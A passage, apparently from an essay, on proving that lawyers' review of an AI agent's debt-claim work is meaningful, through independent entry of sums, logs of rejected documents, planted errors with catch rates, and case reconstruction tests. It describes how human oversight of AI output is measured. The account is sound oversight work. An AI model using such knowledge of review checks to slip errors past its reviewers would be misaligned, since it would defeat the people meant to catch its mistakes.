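Other evidence is harder to fake. If the software made Marsh enter the sum owed before showing her the agent's figure, the record contains her independent judgement. If she rejected a document and the log shows that it was never sent or filed, her decision had an effect. Seeded errors show how often she catches mistakes when she doesn't know she is being tested.

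Reid and colleagues suggest another test, in which reviewers reconstruct a sample of finished cases, explaining what happened, what evidence was used and where someone could have intervened. The organisation measures how accurate the reviewers are and how long they take. The debt firm could give Tom Reid the record of matter 212 and ask him why the claim was for £4,400, because if he can't tell, a regulator won't be able to either.

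The panel preferred a culture of curiosity to stricter approval procedures. Curious lawyers probably do make better reviewers, but a firm can show a court that its lawyers caught 28 of 40 planted errors, not how curious they were. The catch rate also only describes their reviewing in general. A client who has lost money will ask about one particular approval, so a good catch rate would not have helped Pressler explain the four seconds.
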